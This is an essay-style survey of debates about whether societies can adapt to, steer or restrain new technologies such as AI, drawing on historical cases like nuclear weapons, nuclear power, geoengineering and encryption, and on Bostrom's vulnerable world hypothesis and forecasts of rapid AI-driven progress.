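| Invention of new AI methods | Large language models | Limited hardware, high costs and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
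| Innovation, meaning the development of products | An AI code editor | The difficulty of making products reliable when errors are costly |
| Adoption by individuals and firms | People creating simple apps with AI | The time that users need to change their habits and learn to avoid risks |
| Diffusion through society | Extreme personalisation | The need to change organisations, laws and social norms |

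Games and driving illustrate the difference between invention and innovation. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This process took more than two decades because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road can kill people, so developers had to make their tests more ambitious gradually.

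Adoption can go wrong even after a product appears to work. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever errors are serious.

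"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that AI's effects on the economy would be gradual even if researchers could invent new methods arbitrarily fast, because most benefits and risks come from deployment. The rest of the argument depends on this premise about deployment, since slow adoption by offices and hospitals would not protect anyone from an AI system that caused serious harm while its developers were still testing it.

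Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend building resilience. They want governments to act before harm occurs so that it does less damage when it does occur. They favour a free press, more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for computer networks, all of which would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also favour competition and the open release of models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

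"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. It argues that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. It also argues that if a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want a great deal of deliberate adaptation, but they see no need for a central decision on whether or when AI should arrive.

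### The 2026 defence

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but rejected the conclusion about safety. He argued that AI has dangerous capabilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In a 2026 reply that the Knight First Amendment Institute published, Kapoor and Narayanan first tried to say what makes an intervention extraordinary. They named three marks:

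- It restricts an activity because of harms that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated them.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Precaution can still be justified on this view, as it can on Wildavsky's.

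Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that restrictions on AI would gain little time. Controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and the controls were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were at most months behind the best closed ones when they wrote. They accept that a short delay before release, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, can help defenders prepare. To delay capabilities longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps the publication of research, as the United States once tried to restrict encryption software.

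Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that resilience works is computer security. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed repairs faster, rather than rationing access to computers. Automated tools that anyone could download had long been finding flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. Still, for a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan think government action might have reduced the damage.

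Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers do not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while the hospital under attack must first find money, train staff and replace old software. The stages that delay AI's benefits also delay its defensive uses, especially in the schools, power grids and small public agencies that the two consider badly defended, so slow adoption can leave a society more exposed to misuse.

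Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and somebody to warn thousands of organisations in time. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government is bad at such ordinary policymaking, after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing. They suspect that extraordinary measures attract people partly because a president can order them unilaterally.

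They answer that better policymaking would help with every later technology, whereas a defence that relied on restriction could fail if someone found a cheaper way to train models. This is a good reason to invest in resilience, but a weaker reason to expect that the investment will happen in time. A government too disorganised to strengthen its hospitals might still be able to impose a rule on a few large companies.

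### When adopters and victims are different people

Commenters on Hanson's post *Assimilated Futures* raised a more general problem with his claim. One pointed out that societies have laws and customs to restrain people who gain by hurting others, and that the worry is whether these restraints can keep up. Generals can start using atomic bombs before the norms of warfare change. Another commenter wrote that they had less say than specialised groups over which technologies shape their life.

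Hanson's limit applies to the people who adopt a technology. They will not use it until they can fit it into their own work, but their adoption is not evidence that everyone else is coping. American companies quickly began using container shipping and the interstate highways, which allowed them to move factories out of the old city centres. The workers who stayed behind had no say in the decision, and their difficulties did little to slow the moves.

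A defender of Hanson could reply that people who are harmed will sue, boycott or vote, and so slow adoption. This does happen, as in two cases from Narayanan and Kapoor. Cruise put its self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, partly because of safety failures. These cases suggest that harm slows adoption when its cause is plain and the company's reputation suffers at once, as usually happens when a car hits somebody.

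Social media companies faced much less pressure. Critics blame their recommendation systems for many social problems, but researchers dispute how much harm these systems cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Meanwhile, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations. Users had adopted the product quickly and easily, which should have been a sign, by Hanson's argument, that society was keeping up.

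Even the pressure on car companies took a long time to develop. In the early decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. By the time Waymo and Cruise entered the industry, the public had learned from more than a century of accidents to blame manufacturers.

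## The view that societies can choose which technologies to develop

Some writers think societies can choose which technologies to develop before they have to adapt to them. A country can stop a technology, as Italy did when it closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987. It can slow one, as ethics committees do when they demand more evidence before a medical trial. It can also change the direction of research, for instance by taxing carbon so that carmakers work harder on cleaner engines.

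Stopping a technology, slowing it and changing its direction require different amounts of cooperation. A worldwide stop fails if even one capable developer carries on, and it has to last for as long as anyone wants the technology. A delay can succeed when only some developers hold back. Changing direction works by making another line of research more attractive, so it doesn't require anyone to hold back. Stopping and slowing are both forms of technological restraint, which means delaying, limiting or forgoing a technology that some actor has an incentive to pursue.

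### Changing the direction of research

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically make most people richer, and that whether it does is "an economic, social, and political choice". They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that when workers produce more, everyone shares in the gains. In one of their examples, better farming methods enriched medieval lords, but the peasants gained no wealth over 200 years, according to the summary *The Direction of Technology*.

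This example concerns who received the gains, which the lords could have shared while using the same plough. In Project Syndicate's *The Political Economy of Technology*, William Janeway similarly calls the division of costs and benefits a matter of social choice.

Acemoglu has other evidence that people can change which technologies inventors work on. Companies do research where they expect profit, and profit can be a poor guide to social value. A drug company that can charge far above cost for treating a disease, but not for preventing it, will put too much research into treatment. Pollution that costs the polluter nothing distorts research in the same way. Acemoglu (2023) modelled these effects in *Distorted Innovation* and found suggestive evidence of large distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy.

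Governments can use prices to partly correct which technologies get developed. *Climate Change and Technology* (Acemoglu, 2014) lists studies in which taxes or market prices changed what companies developed. Manufacturers developed more efficient air conditioners after oil prices jumped, and carbon taxes significantly changed the direction of innovation in the car industry. The taxes steered innovation with little planning, because officials did not have to choose an engine design.

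Energy technology is easier to steer than automation because governments can measure and tax carbon emissions, while there is no agreed measure of how far a machine replaces workers instead of helping them. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith was not persuaded that innovation needs to be steered away from automation.

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the completion conjecture, wrote in 2002 that it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He called his strategy differential technological development. The introduction *Differential technological development* reproduces the 2019 wording of the strategy, which is to slow harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster),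 and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such risk.

Locks on nuclear weapons are an example of a protective technology. The United States developed Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from arming a bomb without authorisation. It then shared the technology with the Soviet Union, according to the political scientist Robert Trager (*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, 2022). Both countries became safer from accidents and rogue officers without having to give up any weapons.

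Few technologies are as purely protective as a lock. According to a commenter who disagreed with it, the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues against steering because a technology's benefits and harms are hard to predict, a dangerous technology may protect people from another danger, and those who do the steering have motives besides the public good. These objections are strongest against slowing a technology, since mistakenly speeding up the development of a lock wastes only money.

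### Collections of restraint

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back from developing technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and listed valuable ones that people seem to have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including fracking, human cloning and much medical research. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

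Grace added that small obstacles can also delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. She concluded that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in a comment on Grace's essay that her proposals for slowing AI were very different from one another and that some were not really about slowing it. Her historical examples also need to be sorted by whether anyone chose the delay. Penicillin is good evidence that a valuable invention can be delayed, but nobody chose that delay, so it is weak evidence of a society's power to choose.

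AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower rule, including only cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A firm that drops a machine because it would lose money doesn't qualify. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen other candidates, including airships and ozone-destroying chemicals, that the group considers plausible but has not studied.

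The best-known method of geoengineering would put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Both attempts at an outdoor experiment between 2010 and 2023 still failed, mainly because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering and environmental groups campaigned against the tests. Opponents object that nobody has shown such experiments to be safe, though their opposition is one reason that evidence is missing.

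Individual countries had much less incentive to use solar geoengineering than the global benefit suggests. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the world's gain. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, disputes the benefit itself and opposes even research, partly on the grounds that climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies.

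Restraint over geoengineering may weaken as the planet warms. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes a growing tendency to present the technology as an emergency remedy. In June 2026, scientists quoted by CleanTechnica complained that nobody had yet rigorously modelled and compared the possible schemes.

In human challenge trials, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to a disease. Ordinary trials take longer because researchers have to wait for participants to catch the disease. The organisation 1DaySooner found 38,000 people willing to volunteer for COVID-19 challenge trials, but the first trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that earlier trials could have saved two months and, worldwide, trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives.

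That estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, although AI Impacts also reports that preparation takes at least eight months. A team that started in January 2020 would have been ready in September and finished in November, when the ordinary trials were ending. Challenge trials could have saved the two months only if someone had prepared before the pandemic or skipped steps. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes another study that put the possible saving at one to eight months. Wilbur Chen, who has run challenge trials for cholera, warned in an article published by the Pulitzer Center that trials with COVID-19 would be far riskier.

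American law lets review boards block such research. AI Impacts points out that a board may be disgraced if it approves a trial that people later consider unethical, but it gets little credit if a trial leads to a discovery. The boards also had no share in the billions that drug companies stood to earn from getting a vaccine sooner.

The researcher Matthijs Maas listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, though he said many needed much more analysis. He discusses some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. American designers never built Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

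Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built are less memorable than those that were. But the cases on his list stem from a mix of fear, cost, bureaucratic quarrels and plain error, and some of his explanations are doubtful. He writes that early electric cars lost to petrol cars because drivers saw the latter as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation. Three better-documented cases allow a closer look at when restraint works.

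### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. There were four at the time, and there are nine today. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his forecast was partly a warning, and nobody knows how many states would have built bombs if governments had ignored it. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

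States had a strong incentive to build a nuclear bomb because it can deter a much more powerful enemy. Many instead accepted an alliance with a country that already had one. Trager suggests that a similar bargain could work for newer weapons. A few states would keep the weapon, giving them a reason to stop others from getting it, and those that give it up would receive security guarantees. He contrasts this with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed when the Soviet Union refused strict inspection. He writes that, in general, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

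About 190 states eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but control depended more on the few countries that could supply the equipment to make the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Those suppliers could refuse to sell, and inspectors could look for the large plants that make these materials. The treaty also promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. Trager notes that some critics think this help led states to start weapons programmes they would not otherwise have had.

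Nuclear inspections are cheap by military standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries them out, has a regular budget of a few hundred million euros a year. But enforcing limits on nuclear weapons has also involved sanctions, promises to defend allies, and war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. There is no meaningful figure for the total cost of enforcement, because these alliances and wars also served other purposes.

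### Nuclear power in the United States

Protesters stopped individual nuclear power stations in the United States, starting with one at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but no president, referendum or national ban ended construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes the near halt in building to increasingly strict safety rules, which regulators sometimes changed while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists intended this result or whether regulators simply had no reason to care about getting plants built.

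AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that the slowdown in nuclear construction then sustained itself, because with few new orders, American builders stopped learning how to build plants more cheaply, and high costs discouraged further orders. Of the American reactors begun after 1978, the first to be completed were two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, begun in 2013. They came online about seven years late and cost nearly $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026).

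Regulation may not fully explain American reactor costs. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* attributes them to the American practice of treating each reactor as a unique project, whereas France and South Korea repeated their designs. The second new reactor at Vogtle cost much less than the first. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that some countries avoided a similar rise in costs and concludes that policy choices caused the American one. Both explanations could be right, since builders can hardly repeat a design while the rules keep changing.

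AI Impacts also estimated what the country gave up. If reactors replaced coal in supplying another fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, at $20 less per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. Coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so the higher figures apply only if nuclear power replaced all of it.

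Electricity companies had good substitutes for nuclear power, and much of its benefit would have gone to people breathing cleaner air instead of to the companies. Competition from abroad was also weak. A French reactor cannot take customers from a power company in Ohio, so the United States could limit nuclear power without other countries' agreement. Control was easy too, because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret or run one without uranium.

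The near halt has lasted for decades but may not be permanent. Technology companies now want more electricity for AI, and some are buying power from existing reactors or helping to restart old ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *New Nuclear Responsibility*, by Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, describes a possible revival but warns that delays and overruns have ended such hopes before.

### American encryption controls

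Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could generally export software with 40-bit keys, which gave an eavesdropper about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys to try. American customers could buy software with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many attempts. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from an exported web browser in eight days.

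In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption that soon spread overseas through the internet. The federal government investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, taking advantage of looser export rules for printed matter, and volunteers outside the United States later scanned the printed code of a newer version. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials kept a copy of the key, but hardly anyone wanted it. In January 2000 the United States lifted most restrictions on exporting encryption in ordinary consumer products.

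Private companies had strong incentives to use and sell encryption. Online shops needed it to take card payments safely, and software companies lost foreign sales when they could offer only a weak version. No substitute did the same job. The United States would have needed the agreement of every country with capable programmers to keep strong encryption from spreading. It had no scarce material to withhold, and programs cost almost nothing to copy.

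The export controls slowed ordinary users' access to strong encryption for some years and also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the old, weak export-grade keys, which programmers had left in the software long after the rules changed.

### Whether anyone gave up something valuable

Sceptics can object that most technologies on these lists were not worth having. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous. AI Impacts considers a version of this objection the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because it is often unclear who could have captured the value. Maas replies that people tend to conclude later that an abandoned technology was never viable, even when fear or a treaty commitment was part of the reason it was abandoned.

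Countries that closed working power stations provide a better test because they already knew the technology worked. Italy had shut all four of its nuclear plants by 1990, and a later pro-nuclear government put the cost at more than €50 billion. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by AI Impacts, found that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the avoided nuclear waste and accident risk at about $0.2 billion a year.

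Supporters of restraint often cite the countries that gave up nuclear power to show that societies can turn down a valuable technology. The same example is also evidence that these countries chose badly, and that public fear after a memorable accident can lead a country to replace one danger with a larger one.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Incentive | Substitute | Who had to agree | Physical bottleneck | Result |
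|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very strong for threatened states | Alliances | A few suppliers and major powers, then most states | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Slower spread |
| US nuclear power | Moderate for electricity companies | Coal and gas | One country | Large plants and uranium | Almost no new plants for decades |
| Geoengineering | Huge for the world, much smaller for one country | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | Research funders, and any country able to act | Little beyond suitable aircraft | Little research and no large-scale use |
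| COVID-19 challenge trials | Billions of dollars for drug companies | Ordinary trials | Review boards and medicines regulators | Specially grown virus and isolation units | Too late to speed up the first vaccines |
| Strong encryption | Strong for companies and users | None | Every country with capable programmers | None | Worldwide spread |

In the four cases where restraint had a large effect, the developers needed nuclear material, a building licence, research money or ethical approval from people who would gain little if the project went ahead. A programmer outside the United States, by contrast, needed nothing from American officials.

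Substitutes also made restraint easier to accept. In Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, the sociologist Zahar Koretsky describes the replacement of incandescent light bulbs as a rare agreement between industry, governments and consumers. They could agree partly because other bulbs still gave people light. A physical bottleneck helped restrain nuclear weapons, but geoengineering has stalled without much of one.

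Maas adds that projects a single country or institution gave up often took a long time to build, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, and that one institution controlled the whole effort. He thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI.

Five cases cannot establish which of these conditions matters most. Even if each of the table's four conditions were either present or absent, there would be 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The cases are also not a random sample. AI Impacts and Maas looked for examples of restraint, so their lists cannot show how often attempts at it fail. Trager mentions some older attempts that belong in such a count. The medieval Catholic Church tried to ban projectile weapons between Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas and the dropping of bombs from balloons. Less than twenty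 years later, both sides in the First World War were using gas and bombing cities from the air.

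## The view that past adaptation is no guide to the next technologies

When a car design turns out to be dangerous, some people die, investigators find out why, and courts or legislators make the manufacturer change it. Much successful adaptation to technology has worked by this kind of trial and error. Some writers accept that record but doubt it is a reliable guide to engineered organisms or advanced AI. Trial and error works only if enough people survive the error, have time to learn from it before the next one, and still have the power to change what went wrong.

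Any one of these conditions could fail even if the others held. An engineered plague could kill so many people that society had no second chance to adapt. Inventions could arrive so fast that every law was out of date by the time it passed. Or people could see that society was going badly wrong but be unable to change it because nobody needed their cooperation any more.

### Errors that a civilisation might not survive

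*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black one, and attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. He adds that the inventions that carried Europeans across the oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them.

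Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, without uranium or plutonium. Szilard could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would soon have made the same discovery. No government could have confiscated all the glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would destroy a city whatever the punishment.

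The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present state, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

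Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than twice that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a technology could cause such devastation.

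| Type | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy, and a few people want it | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, gain by using a devastating technology | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out, so that each side wants to strike first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
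| 0 | People take ordinary care, but the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the planet into another form of matter |

Scientists have made the kind of error that the last type involves. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, they calculated that the bomb would explode with a force of 6 megatons. It produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the reaction. During the Second World War, physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right that it would not.

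### What a thousand safe inventions would prove

Small risks add up if people keep taking them. If each new invention had a 0.1% chance of ruining civilisation, independently of the others, the chance of ruin over a thousand inventions would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). Nobody knows the real chance per invention, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.01%, the chance of ruin would be under 10%.

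The same arithmetic shows that a good record can prove little. If each of the hundred or so major inventions that Scott Alexander counted had carried a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity, people would still have had a 90% chance of surviving them all. At 3% each, that chance would have been only about 5%. A hundred safe inventions are therefore strong evidence against a risk of 3% each, but almost no evidence against 0.1%. The record is even weaker evidence because nobody would be here to count the inventions if one had wiped out humanity.

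The 63% figure assumes that inventions are independent and equally risky, which makes the urn a poor model of invention. The inventions may not be independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no possible technology is a black ball, and a 10% chance that each invention has a 1% chance of being one. The average risk for the first draw is still 0.1%, but the chance of drawing a black ball in a thousand draws is only about 10%. Some inventions, such as vaccines, also reduce the danger from others, so the risk per invention need not stay constant.

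People can also learn something about a ball before they draw it. Bostrom concedes that in a more realistic urn, the balls would have different textures that give clues to their colour, elastic bands would join some of them together, and many hands would reach in at once. Biologists already have such a clue about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and some of them want nobody to create it. By Bostrom's own definition, a technology's colour also depends partly on the society that develops it. A weapon that would ruin a world of rival states might do little harm if the world could enforce a ban on it.

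These objections undermine any particular estimate of the risk, but they do not justify inferring future safety from past survival, because nobody knows whether the next thousand inventions will resemble the last thousand.

### The cure that Bostrom considers

Bostrom doubts that persuasion could deal with a weapon that anyone can make. Even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because one person with a very powerful weapon might be enough to cause it. He concludes that a general defence would require far more effective policing and global governance. He illustrates this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to officers, who can send police or a drone. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less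 than 1% of world output.

He also argues that governments might have to build such a system before they know they need it. Within days of a laboratory publishing a result, a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon, but a reliable surveillance network would take years to build. International agreement can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

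A government could use the tags to crush its opponents. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and says he is not judging whether such a system would be worth having overall. He quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance network, once established, "would be difficult to dismantle". A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. These safeguards could therefore destroy people's ability to correct mistakes, which trial and error also requires. Harsh policing might also turn some people into the enemies it was meant to catch.

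Bostrom answers that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use of the system, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. Nobody has shown that such safeguards would last for generations. He also suggests narrower measures, which carry less political risk, such as checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines. These measures would protect only against dangers already foreseen.

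### A century of technology in ten years

Even an error that kills few people can be hard to correct if ten more occur before anyone has dealt with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. That period would begin soon after AI matched human researchers, perhaps after a few years' delay.

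To illustrate the pace, they imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The project to build the atomic bomb would have started in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and "filled with far more risks".

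Human thought would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, American regulators held their advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

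The estimate starts from a standard economic model of research. More researchers produce faster progress, but they increasingly duplicate one another's work, and discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. If *S* is total research effort and *A* is the level of technology, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4). To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once (10 to the power 1/0.75). It would then have to grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%, to offset the rising difficulty. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620, times its original level.

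The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the effective number of AI researchers could. In their conservative case, developers stop increasing the computing power they use to train models, but the methods still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available for running models doubles each year. Together these give fivefold growth a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. That is far more than 620, and they calculate that it would produce as much progress as over 300 years at the present rate.

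The weakest assumption is that thinking can replace experiments. Drug trials take time, and a laboratory can use only so many ideas at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, use simulations and reanalyse old data. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, still well below ten million. But in a note they consider a harsher model, in which extra researchers soon have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth to only about 20% a year, and a century of progress in a decade would need about 15%. The 20% figure leaves out the growing difficulty of discovery, and they admit that with this included "the case no longer seems clear".

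A century's worth of progress might also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than particle physics or drug development, and they average progress across fields. Ten years of extraordinary progress in mathematics would disrupt society less than ten years in which medicine, weapons and manufacturing all changed as much as they did in the twentieth century.

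Narayanan and Kapoor's point that inventions take time to spread applies here too. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept it, and do not claim that average incomes would double within the decade, because the gains might take time to reach the whole economy. But an army can adopt a new weapon before the rest of the economy changes, and a small group with advanced AI could seize power before most workplaces had learned to use it. The estimate therefore gives more reason to worry about these dangers than about changes to jobs or daily habits.

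MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until advanced AI arrives, because it could give people better advice about how to adapt, but they think other decisions have to come earlier. One is an agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives. Such an agreement is easier to reach while nobody knows who will be ahead, and a government that already dominates the others has little reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want democratic countries to spread data centres and essential parts of chip production among themselves, so that no single country controls the technology.

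Their list also includes the questions of who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have, if such minds ever exist. Early settlers of space might be able to keep others out indefinitely. Drafting rules now is much easier than negotiating them during a scramble, even though these problems sound remote. Training officials to use AI tools, and removing rules that needlessly stop them, would help even if progress turned out to be much slower.

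### When institutions no longer need people

People might survive all their mistakes, have decades to study them, and still be unable to correct them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people reasonably well largely because they need people's work. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote and choose what to buy. They also have influence because their work is needed, but they rarely notice this because it has always been true. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, both forms of influence could weaken, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction or tried to seize power.

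About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If machines replaced workers, less money would reach households, and companies would have more reason to serve whoever controlled the machines. People might still grow richer from investments or government payments while losing their say in what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid them for land and energy, and necessities could become unaffordable.

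States depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A ruler who mistreats the people too badly risks a revolt, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Machines would carry out that order, and taxes on AI companies could pay for the machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

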